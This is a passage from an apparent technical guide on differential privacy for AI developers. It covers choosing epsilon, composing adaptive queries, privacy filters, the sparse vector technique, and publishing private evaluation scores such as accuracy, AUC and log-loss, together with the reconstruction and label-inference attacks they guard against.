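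Zhu and Castro Fernandez therefore keep ε secret in the basic version of their method and claim that the answer is still differentially private. That claim is doubtful, because removing one person can change ε and so the spread of the noise. Very large errors could then be far more likely with that person's data than without it, or far less likely, with no finite limit on the ratio. A second version adds noise to the search for ε so that the publisher can release ε. In the experiments, this search alone had an ε of 1, ten times the ceiling in the category example.

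They also tested whether the scores help people choose. Of 100 recruits with a background in computing or mathematics, 56 passed a quiz on differential privacy and chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for two statistics. All 56 saw how accurate the answers would be, and 27 also saw the range of risk scores. For both statistics, 19 of those 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the choices of the other 29 were more spread out.

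Agreement doesn't show that 1.5 or 2 was a good choice, and the scale didn't offer anything as low as 0.1. The way the scores were presented also affected the choices. When another 20 people saw the scores as histograms, eight of them chose 3.5 or more for one of the statistics. Perhaps they saw that most people had low scores and worried less about the few with high ones. All the participants played the publisher, so the study doesn't measure what people in a dataset would accept.

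### From ε to the chance of a successful attack

A ceiling on ε can be stricter than necessary if the publisher overestimates the risk. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives a single limit on the success of three kinds of attack: singling someone out, inferring a fact about them, and reconstructing their record.

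They start with an attacker who tries to tell whether a record is in the data. Let f(a) be the lowest possible rate of missed records when the rate of false alarms is a. If an attack would succeed with probability b without the published result, its chance of success with the result is at most

1 − f(b).

The curve f describes the noise more fully than a single pair of ε and δ. With Gaussian noise, a high ε at a tiny δ may reflect very rare results, while typical results reveal much less. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* reports one setting with Gaussian noise where the standard conversion gives a maximum risk of 99% and the new one gives 26%.

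For the state-level data from the 2020 census, with an ε of 10.6, the standard conversion implies that an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues lower this bound to 52 points, which is still a large increase, though it is the worst case over all initial chances of success.

Kulynych and colleagues also report that an attacker trying to infer a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would gain less than 0.001 points of accuracy. But guessing that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time, so even the raw data could improve the attacker's accuracy by only 0.01 points. The gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the one person in 10,000 who is ill. They also warn that publishers could make a release look safer by choosing a convenient starting point.

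The new limit is most useful for trained models. In one test, a small language model was trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, with the rise in an attacker's chance of success capped at 15 points. The more precise calculation needed less noise, so accuracy rose from 52% to 70% at the same permitted risk. The new limit makes little difference for a single count with Laplace noise. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's chance can rise by at most 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 under the standard conversion.

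### What do people accept in experiments?

Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, asked 311 people, most of them in the UK, whether they would share sensitive text. One group imagined giving medical records to a research charity, and the other 30 days of chat messages to a charity building a language-learning app. Each person made 225 decisions, covering nine values of ε and five dataset sizes.

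Instead of ε, participants saw a statement that data misuse could occur in 1 out of some number of cases. The researchers calculated that number from ε and the size of the dataset. As ε rose, people became less willing to share. The table shows the ε at which half the responses were refusals. A zero means that most responses were refusals at any ε.

| People in the imagined dataset | Chat messages | Medical records |
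|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 2.18 |
| 1 million | 1.58 | 4.02 |
| 10 million | 3.01 | 5.93 |
| All sizes together | 0.17 | 2.09 |

People were more protective of their chats than of their medical records, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. This matters to AI developers, who store many conversations. The purpose of using the data may also have influenced people, since medical research could seem more worthwhile than a language app.

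Taken literally, the thresholds would allow a developer to publish one count accurate to within 50 from a medical dataset of 1,000 people, which needs an ε of 0.06, but no counts from a chat dataset of 10,000 people. Half the responses at a threshold are still refusals, though, so a developer who used it as an upper limit could lose many contributors.

The increase with dataset size calls for even more caution. The researchers' formula gives lower odds of misuse for larger datasets, so participants were responding to those odds. But at the same ε, an attacker who already knows everyone else's data gains at least as much from a large dataset as from a small one. Participants who agreed to share at ε = 5.93 had not been told that such an attacker could go from even odds to 99.7% certainty.

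The choices were also hypothetical, and participants received the same £1.50 whatever they decided. The median session lasted about ten minutes, which leaves less than three seconds per decision. The study is good evidence that willingness depends on the type of data and on how researchers describe the risk, but weak evidence for any particular maximum privacy loss that people will accept.

### People who were never asked

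A more basic objection is that people whose text a developer scraped from the web never had a choice. They received no payment, cast no vote and may not know they are in the data.

For data that has already been collected, Hsu and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the publisher asks how much it would have had to pay people if they had been free to refuse. If the amount is small, the expected harm is small and the study can go ahead. This is a reasonable test of harm, but it doesn't establish consent, and a hypothetical payment of 50 cents doesn't compensate anyone. The developer would also estimate E itself, even though it benefits from a higher ε.

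A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by surveying people similar to those in the data, or by having an outside body set the ceiling. It could also publish the ceiling and the reasons for it. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan found no clear consensus among practitioners on how to choose ε, and they propose a public Epsilon Registry where organisations would share such details. Outsiders could then challenge an unusually high figure. These steps would not amount to permission from the people in the data, but the developer would no longer be the only one judging their risk.

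A second reply is that the scraping and the statistic are separate decisions. Someone can object to the scraping and still lose almost no privacy when the developer publishes a count at ε = 0.1. The count might even help people by showing them that the developer used data like theirs. This is a good argument for publishing a protected count, as long as the developer doesn't use the low ε to excuse taking the text.

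The argument also requires ε to cover everything from one person. Kulynych and colleagues note that this is often infeasible for web text because information about someone can appear in many documents, and that a single document is a more practical unit. Ana might accept an ε of 0.1 for herself. If the developer's guarantee applies that ε to each document and 50 documents mention her, her total ε could be as high as 5. With E = $5, her price under the model would then be $737 instead of 53 cents.

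## What breaks when each query depends on earlier answers?

When researchers can send a developer their own questions, they choose each one after reading the last answer, so the questions are called adaptive queries. For example, someone who learns that about 1,200 contributors share a diagnosis may ask how many of them are under 30, then how many of those live in one region. The developer therefore can't list every figure before adding noise, as it could when publishing a page of counts.

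Privacy losses still add up when queries are adaptive, but a noise level planned for a known list of queries no longer guarantees the planned privacy. For example, an ε of 0.12 was enough to keep the counts for 20 age bands within 50 of their true values, because each contributor belongs to only one band. If users instead ask 20 questions of their own, one person could affect all 20 answers. With the same noise, the total ε could then be 2.4, and an attacker who starts from even odds could reach 92% certainty instead of 53%.

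### Why the losses still add up

Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and compare how likely each is to produce the whole exchange between a user and the service. The logarithm of that ratio splits into one term for each answer:

ln( P[exchange | D] / P[exchange | D′] ) = Σ ln( P[answer i | everything before it, D] / P[answer i | everything before it, D′] ).

Choosing the questions adds nothing to the total privacy loss, because a user who has seen only the earlier answers picks the next question with the same probability whichever dataset produced them. Each answer adds at most its own ε, so the total loss is at most the sum of the epsilons, however the user chooses the questions.

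This bound always holds, but it can grow too large to guarantee meaningful protection. Suppose a service answers the diagnosis count at ε = 0.05 and draws fresh noise each time. One answer has a standard deviation of about 28 people. A user who asks the same question 400 times and averages the answers reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, so the average is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. The total ε is now 20, so the guarantee no longer rules out the user learning anyone's data with near certainty.

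### How many accurate answers can a dataset give?

Averaging reveals one number, but Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker can recover almost everyone's data by asking more varied questions. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, their paper introduced such attacks and led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

In this model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as 1 if they have a diagnosis and 0 if they don't. The attacker forms a random group by tossing a coin for each person, asks how many people in the group have a 1, and repeats this with new groups. The attacker then searches for a list of n bits that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about many people would give counts that are off by roughly √n for some groups, so if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, any list that fits must be right about nearly everyone. The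 attack needs on the order of n(log n)² questions and a feasible amount of computing.

For 10,000 contributors, √n is 100. Rounding every answer to the nearest 10 changes it by at most 5, which is too little to stop the attack. Banning follow-up questions would not help either, because the attacker can write all the questions in advance. A textbook by Dwork and Roth states a general law that a publisher who answers too many questions too accurately will always expose the people in the data. A service therefore can't promise to answer unlimited questions with an error within 10. It has to limit the number of questions or let the error grow.

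### How fast does the loss really grow?

Simple addition assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible and that all the answers point the same way, which is very unlikely over 400 answers. When the noise is large, each answer is nearly as likely to point away from Ana's presence in the data as towards it, so most of the evidence cancels out. An attacker who knows everyone else's data, starts from even odds and makes the best use of all 400 answers would guess correctly about 69% of the time.

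Advanced composition takes this into account. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give the total as

ε = √( 2 ln(1/δ′) × Σ εᵢ² ) + Σ εᵢ (e^εᵢ − 1)/(e^εᵢ + 1).

The second term is the average drift towards the truth, and the first allows for an unlucky run of answers that point the same way. A worse run is still possible, so the publisher must accept a small failure probability δ′, even if every answer has Laplace noise and a δ of zero. The table uses a δ′ of one in a million.

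| Answers, each at ε = 0.05 | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 400 | 20 | 5.76 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 39 |

Both bounds are valid, so the publisher can use whichever is smaller. Simple addition gives the smaller bound for up to about 30 answers, and advanced composition does for longer lists. Advanced composition lowers the bound substantially for 400 answers, but the resulting ε of 5.76 still allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.7%, apart from the one-in-a-million exception.

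When the epsilons are small, the total epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. To keep the total fixed, the noise in each answer must grow at about the same rate. The reconstruction attack shows that publishers can't do much better. With n people in the data and about n questions, or somewhat more, errors far below √n expose nearly everyone.

### When users choose the epsilons too

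The formula lets users choose their questions as they go, but it requires the developer to fix the number of queries and the ε of each one in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues drew attention to this condition in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) and asked what happens without it. Users often break the condition. They ask for a more accurate answer when a rough one looks interesting, or stop when they have found what they wanted, which amounts to setting every later ε to zero.

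Stopping early can invalidate the advanced formula's guarantee, which depends on chance. The actual privacy loss goes up and down with each answer, and after any fixed number of answers it exceeds the bound with a probability of at most δ. But a user who watches the answers can stop when the loss is unusually high, and the loss is more likely to cross the bound at some point than to be above it at one particular point. Simple addition doesn't have this problem when δ is zero, because no single answer's loss can exceed its ε. Rogers and colleagues prove that simple addition remains valid when users choose the epsilons.

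A *privacy filter* or a *privacy odometer* can replace the advanced formula. A filter enforces a budget set in advance. Before each query, it combines the new epsilon with the earlier ones and blocks the query if the total would exceed the budget. An odometer has no fixed budget. After each query, it gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far, and with probability 1 − δ all of these limits are correct at once.

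An odometer is harder to design than a filter because its bounds must hold whenever a user might stop. Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer can't always match the advanced formula. The bound from their odometer is looser by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for a dataset of n people, and this gap disappears if δ is far below 1/n, as it usually should be. A developer who has promised people a limit on privacy loss needs a filter. An odometer is more useful for an internal dataset with no agreed limit, where the developer wants to know how much privacy has already been lost.

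The 2016 filter had large constants. For 400 answers at ε = 0.05 and a δ of one in a million, it needs a budget of about 8.6. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this excess. Their filter allows queries to continue as long as

√( 2 ln(1/δ) × Σ εᵢ² ) + ½ Σ εᵢ² ≤ ε,

where ε is the total budget. The same 400 answers then need 5.76, as they would if the developer had fixed every ε beforehand. The next table shows how many counts a service could answer with a total ε of 1.

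| ε per answer | 95% margin of each answer | Answers with simple addition | Answers with the filter (δ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 100 | 349 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 200 | 1,397 |

The filter is therefore useful for a service that gives many very rough answers. For a dataset of a few thousand contributors, a margin of 300 would hide most of what people want to know, so simple addition is better, and it keeps δ at zero.

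### Can more exact accounting help?

Formulas that describe each query with a single ε discard information, because two queries with the same ε can leak in different ways. Software can combine the full distributions of the queries' privacy losses, which gives the exact total loss when the developer fixes each query's privacy properties in advance. An obvious next step is a filter that updates this total as queries come in and stops when it reaches the budget.

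Two groups independently proved in 2026 that such a filter can break its promise: Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. An exaggerated example shows why. An attacker wants to know whether Ana is in the data and starts from even odds. The first query reveals nothing half the time, and otherwise gives a hint that is right 80% of the time. The attacker can then choose one of two follow-ups:

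- Query A always gives a hint, which is right 70% of the time.
- Query B reveals the truth 30% of the time and nothing otherwise.

| Plan | Correct guesses if the first query reveals nothing | Correct guesses if it gives a hint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask A | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Always ask B | 65% | 86% | 75.5% |
| Choose after the first answer | 70% (A) | 86% (B) | 78% |

Neither follow-up takes the attacker above 75.5% when each path is checked separately, so a filter that works this way allows both. But the attacker reaches 78% by asking A after a blank and B after a hint. Tran and colleagues show that this can happen with the kind of query developers use to train private models, in which Gaussian noise protects a random sample of the data.

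Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, exact accounting is safe for every possible budget only if all combinations of the permitted queries can be ranked from least to most revealing. A and B can't be ranked this way, because which one helps more depends on what the attacker already suspects. Exact filters do work for Gaussian queries, which can be ranked. Even when exact accounting fails, the true ε and δ for a broad class of queries exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It is still not known whether the actual excess is that large.

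They also propose a filter that avoids the problem by tracking the remaining budget instead of the amount users have spent. After each query, it sets the new remaining budget low enough that the query and the remainder together never exceed the old budget. One version represents the remainder as a Gaussian query. When each query is tiny compared with the budget, this version allows on average up to π/2 times as many queries with a δ of zero as the earlier Gaussian filter, or about 57% more. A developer could allow no more than that even if no query depended on earlier answers.

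*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) counts what the answers actually revealed instead of what they could have revealed. The paper first shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of publishing Ana's record and otherwise publishes nothing, and the developer accepts a δ of 1%. After a blank answer, the loss so far is zero, so a filter that checks only this loss allows another query. Over 100 queries, the chance of exposing her record is 63%, and it approaches 100% as the queries continue.

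Before the current answer is available, their own filter calculates whether the worst possible next question would be too risky, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the answer about to be released. In their numerical tests, this could allow more releases than filters based on worst-case epsilons. However, the filter has to track the loss for every pair of neighbouring datasets, which would be a lot of work for a service with free-form questions.

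A developer who answers counting queries with Laplace noise and adds up the epsilons can ignore these complications. They matter more for trained models and for services that answer thousands of queries, where adding up the epsilons would use up the privacy budget too soon.

### Accuracy-first releases under one budget

A search for the smallest sufficient ε creates another accounting problem, because nobody knows a query's ε until the query finishes. In 2023, Rogers and colleagues worked out how several such searches can share a budget. The searches' final privacy losses add up, and the total is safe as long as no search can exceed the remaining budget.

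Suppose users want counts accurate to within 2%, the total budget is 1.5, and each search starts at an ε of 0.01 and doubles ε at each step.

| Query | Most the search may use | Search stops at | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 3,000 | 1.50 | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| Count of 150 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.14 |
| Count of 3,000 in another category | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Count of 3,000 in a third category | 0.06 | 0.04, without meeting the tolerance | 0.02 |

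If the developer had set aside 1.28 for every query in case the count was small, the budget would have covered only one query. But the order of the queries matters, and the small group uses as much of the budget as 16 large ones. The last user gets nothing useful, although the search still uses 0.04 of the budget.

For the Brownian mechanism, which searches with Gaussian noise, Rogers and colleagues prove a better rule. When one person can change the statistic by at most 1, a search that stops at a noise variance of t adds 1/(2t) to a running total ρ. The overall ε is then

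ρ + 2√( ρ ln(1/δ) ),

so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of searches, as in advanced composition. Ordinary private queries can draw on the same budget.

The researchers tested this on Reddit comments by publishing counts of how many users had written each of the most common words, with a total ε of 1 and a target error of 1%. The Brownian mechanism returned 152 counts on average, compared with 109 for a search that drew fresh noise at each step. About 97% of the Brownian mechanism's counts and 98% of the other search's counts met the 1% target. The researchers picked the 1,000 candidate words without any privacy protection, which a real service could not do, but both methods had the same advantage. They conjecture that searches with Laplace noise also combine at this slower rate. Without a proof, a developer who uses Laplace noise has to add up the epsilons.

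### What if users exaggerate the accuracy they need?

Only the user knows how much error they can accept, and they can get a more accurate answer by claiming to need one. A journalist who could work with an error of 200 needs an ε of 0.015. If the journalist claims to need the hospital's limit of 10, the answer is 20 times as accurate and uses 20 times as much of the budget.

If the total budget is 1, three such claims leave 0.10, enough for one more count to within 30. A single claim to need an error within 3 uses the whole budget. A hostile user, or a company that wants to deny its rivals access, could easily shut the service down this way. Asking for more certainty has less effect, but an error within 50 with a one-in-a-million chance of a miss still uses 0.28 of the budget instead of 0.06.

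When tolerances are percentages, users can increase the privacy loss without lying about the accuracy they need. Asking for 2% error on a group of 150 people instead of 3,000 raises the loss from 0.08 to 1.28. The defence suggested earlier, a minimum error measured in people, works here too.

Users can also combine their answers. If 400 accounts each ask for the diagnosis count once at ε = 0.05, no single user has done anything unusual, but together they can average 400 answers, just as one person could after asking 400 times.

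### Reusing answers and capping queries

The simplest defence against averaging is to store each noisy answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question. This causes no further privacy loss because the service doesn't use the data again. If a later user needs more accuracy, the developer can use noise reduction to refine the stored answer, and the total privacy loss is then that of the refined answer alone, not the sum for both versions.

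But a user can get around stored answers by asking for the same number in a different way. Adding the number of contributors with the diagnosis who are under 50 to the number who are 50 or over gives a new estimate of the total. Its standard deviation is 40 instead of 28 because both counts contain noise. A user who finds 400 different ways to split the group can average the sums and reduce the standard deviation to 2, almost as low as the 1.4 from repeating the question. Stored answers therefore save budget when honest users ask the same question, but they can't replace a limit on the total budget.

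The limit on total ε has to cover all users combined. With a cap of 0.1 per user and no overall cap, 50 people who share their answers can reach a total ε of 5. An overall cap of 1 holds even if users share answers, but without per-user caps the first few users can use it all up. A service probably needs both caps, plus some check that one person isn't using several accounts.

A cap for each user also gives people a reason to be honest about how much accuracy they need. With a quota of 0.1, a researcher can ask six questions with an error limit of 200 or only one with a limit of 50, so exaggerating now means fewer answers later. This doesn't deter someone who has just one question. That person will claim to need an error within 30, the smallest the quota allows, even if 200 would do. The developer could limit this by offering a short menu of error limits and asking for a reason before granting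 the strictest.

Resetting the cap when the budget runs out doesn't restore the privacy people have already lost. If the data stay the same and the developer renews a budget of 1 every month, the total after a year is 12.

### The sparse vector technique

Some users only need to know whether a count is large enough. A researcher might go through hundreds of diagnoses looking for one with at least 1,000 contributors, expecting most to fall short. The sparse vector technique answers such questions without charging for each "no". Ligett and colleagues use a version of its central algorithm to test models. For counts, it works as follows:

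1. The publisher adds Laplace noise with scale 2Δ/ε to the threshold of 1,000, once, and keeps the result secret.
2. For each question, the publisher adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 4Δ/ε to the true count and compares it with the noisy threshold.
3. If the noisy count is lower, the publisher answers "below" and takes the next question.
4. At the first noisy count that reaches the threshold, the publisher answers "above" and stops.

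The whole run has a privacy loss of at most ε, even if thousands of answers were "below". Removing Ana can lower any of the counts by at most 1. Lowering the noisy threshold by 1 makes up for this in all the "below" answers at once. Because those answers share the same threshold noise, together they add only ε/2 to the privacy loss. The single "above" answer adds the other ε/2.

Suppose the researcher asks about 500 diagnoses and the publisher sets ε to 0.1. With 95% probability, every answer is correct for counts more than about 470 away from the threshold. If the publisher instead released all 500 counts at the same total ε, the margin of error for each count, at the same 95% probability, would be about 46,000 with simple addition and about 11,000 with advanced composition.

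The technique saves budget only if "above" answers are rare. After each one, the publisher must start a new run with new threshold noise to continue, so ten such answers use an ε of 1. The researcher also doesn't learn the count, and estimating it to within 50 uses a further 0.06. A hostile user can set the threshold at zero, get "above" every time and use up the budget, so the technique still needs a cap.

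Several researchers can have sessions open at the same time. Regehr and colleagues cite proofs that interleaving these sessions causes no more privacy loss than running them one after another, as long as the developer fixes their privacy levels in advance. For levels that users choose as they go, Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Haney and colleagues of when filters designed for single-answer queries also work for interactive ones.

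### Publishing a table instead

A developer can avoid most of these problems by closing the query service and publishing one noisy table. Users can then query the table as often as they like, in any order, and combine their results without adding to the privacy loss. The developer can also review all the accuracy requirements before choosing ε and question the strict ones.

A table that sorts contributors into 20 age bands and 20 regions has 400 cells, and each person is counted in only one. At a total ε of 0.12, all 400 noisy counts are within 75 of the true counts with 95% probability. In the query service, 400 answers at ε = 0.05 each had a total ε of 20 by simple addition, because the developer had to allow for questions that counted the same person.

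Planning ahead can help even more with specialised methods that answer a whole batch together. *Make Up Your Mind* (Bun, Steinke and Ullman, 2016) proves that, for one family of statistical queries, a publisher can answer exponentially more queries when they all arrive at once than when it must answer each before seeing the next. For a family of search queries, it proves a similar gap between questions fixed in advance and questions that depend on earlier answers. Many other methods do equally well either way.

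Readers can use the table only for questions that fit its categories. They can't look up a diagnosis that isn't listed, and if they add up 200 cells, the total has a margin of error of about 330. The developer could keep part of the budget for a few later requests and handle them through a filter. It also has to plan for new editions. A contributor who stays in the data for five years appears in ten half-yearly tables, and if each table uses fresh noise at ε = 0.12, the contributor's total ε is 1.2.

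## How should test results on sensitive data be published?

A developer who tests a medical model on patient records usually publishes a few summary scores. The simplest is accuracy, the share of patients for whom the model gave the right answer. An exact score can reveal information about one patient, just as an exact count can. Suppose an attacker can run the model on all 2,000 patients in a test set and knows every diagnosis except Ana's. A published accuracy of 80.05% means the model gave 1,601 right answers. If the attacker counts 1,600 among the other patients, the model must have been right about Ana, so the attacker can read her diagnosis from the model's prediction.

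Noise prevents this with little loss of accuracy. Changing Ana's record alters the number of right answers by at most 1, or 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. At ε = 0.5, Laplace noise therefore adds an error of at most 0.3 points with 95% probability. An attacker who starts from even odds can reach at most 62% certainty.

The 2,000 patients are only a sample of the people the model will serve, so at 80% accuracy the score already has a margin of error of about 1.75 points either way. Adding 0.3 points of noise raises the combined margin to about 1.8 points, so readers lose almost no precision.

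### Results for small groups

| Patients in the group | Error from noise at ε = 0.5 | Sampling error at 80% accuracy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 points | 1.75 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 8 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 12 points | 19 points |

As a group grows, the added noise shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, but sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. The noise is therefore larger than sampling error only in groups of fewer than about 58 patients.

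This conflicts with a good reason for publishing more detail. A model may be right 80% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for one ethnic group, and an overall score would hide that. With 40 patients in the group, a 15-point gap is just larger than the sampling error, but added noise would make it impossible to distinguish from chance.

Publishing several breakdowns makes the conflict worse. If the developer reports results by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and diagnosis, each patient appears in five breakdowns. Keeping the total ε at 0.5 leaves 0.1 for each breakdown, and the noise for a group of 40 rises to 75 points.

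Large test sets can support publishing some results by group. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* reports results by sex and age for 39,809 test images, of which 1,165 come from people under 30. If every image came from a different person, noise at ε = 0.5 would change the under-30 group's accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. But splitting the group again by diagnosis could leave only a few dozen images in some categories.

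The best remedy is to test more people from small groups. Increasing a group from 40 patients to 400 cuts the noise from 15 points to 1.5 and the sampling error from 12 points to 4. A larger ε for small groups would reduce only the noise. If the developer can't find more patients, it should merge small groups or state that the test is too small to judge the model's performance for those groups, which would usually be true even without added noise.

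### Which scores are easy to protect?

Accuracy is easy to protect but often isn't the score doctors need. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of models that predict HIV risk, reports accuracy "only for completeness" because few participants have HIV. If 40 of 2,000 patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate.

A more informative summary counts each kind of right and wrong answer, as in this invented example:

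| | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts illness | 30 | 60 |
| Model predicts no illness | 10 | 1,900 |

Boyd (2014), in *Mitigating the Risks of Thresholdless Metrics in Machine Learning Evaluation*, points out that standard methods can protect any score computed from such a table. Each patient is in only one cell, so the developer can add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to all four counts and calculate as many scores from them as it likes. (Boyd defines neighbours by replacing a patient, which doubles the ε.)

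| Score | Exact value | Error from noise at ε = 0.5, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 0.4 points |
| Precision, the share of predicted illnesses that are real | 33% | 5 points |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 46% | 6 points |
| Recall, the share of ill patients the model finds | 75% | 12 points |

F1 is therefore easy to protect but hard to keep accurate when a disease is rare. The noise in recall is so large because recall depends on only 40 of the 2,000 patients in the test set.

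The AUC (area under the curve) is harder to publish. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. To calculate it, the developer compares every ill patient with every healthy one, so each person affects many comparisons. Boyd proves that changing one record can move the AUC by up to 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. That is 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, but 2.5 percentage points with 40 ill patients.

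The developer can't simply set the noise to match, because the amount of noise would then reveal how many patients are ill. Boyd's solution also considers test sets with other numbers of ill patients, and gives them less weight the more records would have to change. The noise is proportional to

max over i of L(i) × e^(−β|i − n|),

where n is the true number of ill patients, L(i) is the most that one record could move the AUC if i patients were ill, and β depends on the privacy settings. At β = 0.01, this quantity is 0.001 for 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients. For 40 ill patients among 2,000, it is 0.68, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The formula has to allow for a test set with a single ill patient, which is only 39 changes away, and whose AUC could depend entirely on that patient.

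*Differential privacy for classifier evaluation* (Boyd, Lantz and Page, 2015) gives differentially private methods for computing AUC and average precision, a score that gives most weight to the patients the model ranks as most at risk. In the paper's experiments, AUC for 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients was reasonably accurate once ε exceeded 0.25, but average precision had much larger errors. One healthy patient at the top of the ranking can halve the precision there, and with 1,000 ill patients the bound on one record's effect is about 14 times as large for average precision as for AUC.

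*Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) makes AUC easier to publish by protecting only honest users. In an ordinary table of records, one honest user can then change the AUC by at most 1 divided by the number of honest users. Leaving fraudsters unprotected is sensible, but the medical equivalent would protect healthy patients and expose ill ones.

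Log-loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct diagnosis. Each patient's penalty is −ln(p), where p is that probability, and the score is the average penalty. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, so one patient can change the score without limit. If the developer first limits all probabilities to between 1% and 99%, one patient can change the total penalty by at most 4.6. For 2,000 patients at ε = 0.5, the noise in the score stays within about 0.014 with 95% probability, which is small for a score that is often between 0.2 and 0.7.

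### How exact scores reveal diagnoses

An attacker who can choose the predictions can learn far more than one diagnosis from a log-loss. Suppose a competition has three patients, and a participant submits odds of 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 that the patients are ill, which are equivalent to probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. The organiser reports a log-loss of 0.658.

Multiplying by 3 and undoing the logarithm gives 10/72, the product of the probabilities given to the three true diagnoses. The denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 whatever the diagnoses are, and the numerator is the product of the odds for the patients who are ill. Because 2, 3 and 5 are prime, only 2 × 5 gives 10, so the first and third patients are ill and the second is healthy.

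*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that one exact score can reveal every label in a test set of any size. A real leaderboard shows too few digits for that, but the attack in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) recovers labels in batches. An attacker who learned ten patients' diagnoses per submission would need 200 submissions to learn 2,000, and their place on the leaderboard would usually improve during the attack.

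Rounding isn't a reliable defence. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) describes attacks that succeed even when the scores contain some noise. For AUC, Boyd tested an attacker who knows every record but one. The attacker tries each possible diagnosis and rank for the missing patient until the resulting AUC matches the published one. The attacker was usually right when the score was published with many digits. Rounding to fewer digits made the attack less successful but also made the score less precise. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) describes a similar attack on the full curve behind the AUC. Noise calibrated to ε limits all these attacks.

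A more serious problem arises when outsiders submit programs that can access the whole test set. Goldberg and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to know whether Bob is in a private collection of faces. The attacker submits a program that searches for Bob, then recognises faces well if it finds him and badly if it doesn't, so a high score means that Bob is there. They simulated this attack on a benchmark run by the US standards agency NIST, using public photos of celebrities, and correctly identified 98 of 100 people in the collection with no false matches. They told NIST, which has made the attack harder.

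Adding noise helps little here because one record can move the score from very low to very high. For ordinary patient records, the developer can remove the problem by freezing the model before the test and running it on one patient at a time, so that Ana's record affects only her own prediction. This isn't possible for some tasks, such as fraud detection, which requires the network of connections between accounts. The private methods that Goldberg and colleagues tried on such networks had large errors even at an ε of 5.

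Cryptography can keep data private while a statistic is being calculated, but it doesn't limit what people can learn from the published result. *Privacy-preserving AUC computation in distributed machine learning with PHT-meDIC* presents methods that let several hospitals calculate a joint AUC without showing each other their patients' diagnoses. One of these methods gives the exact AUC, and once the hospitals publish it, an attacker can still use it to find a missing diagnosis.

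Many benchmarks with private data rely on releasing only totals. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computer screens, returns only aggregate scores for its private set. It removes samples from future tests if people withdraw their consent, and recommends documenting such changes. However, exact scores for the same model before and after a removal can reveal information about the removed sample, just as two exact counts exposed Ana.

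### Why repeated testing makes scores misleading

Repeated testing can produce misleading scores even if every record is public. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best will partly select for luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records with 10,000 attributes each, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The resulting model scored over 63% on the test set.

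Differential privacy limits this effect because a model can exploit a test set's quirks only if the model depends on the particular records in the set. Suppose a developer sees only private scores, and that replacing one test patient changes the probability of ending up with any given model by a factor of at most e^ε. The final model's chance of being right about a test patient is then at most e^ε times its chance of being right about a new patient from the same population. At ε = 0.1, a model with a true accuracy of 50% can therefore have an expected test accuracy of at most about 55%, however the developer used the earlier scores.

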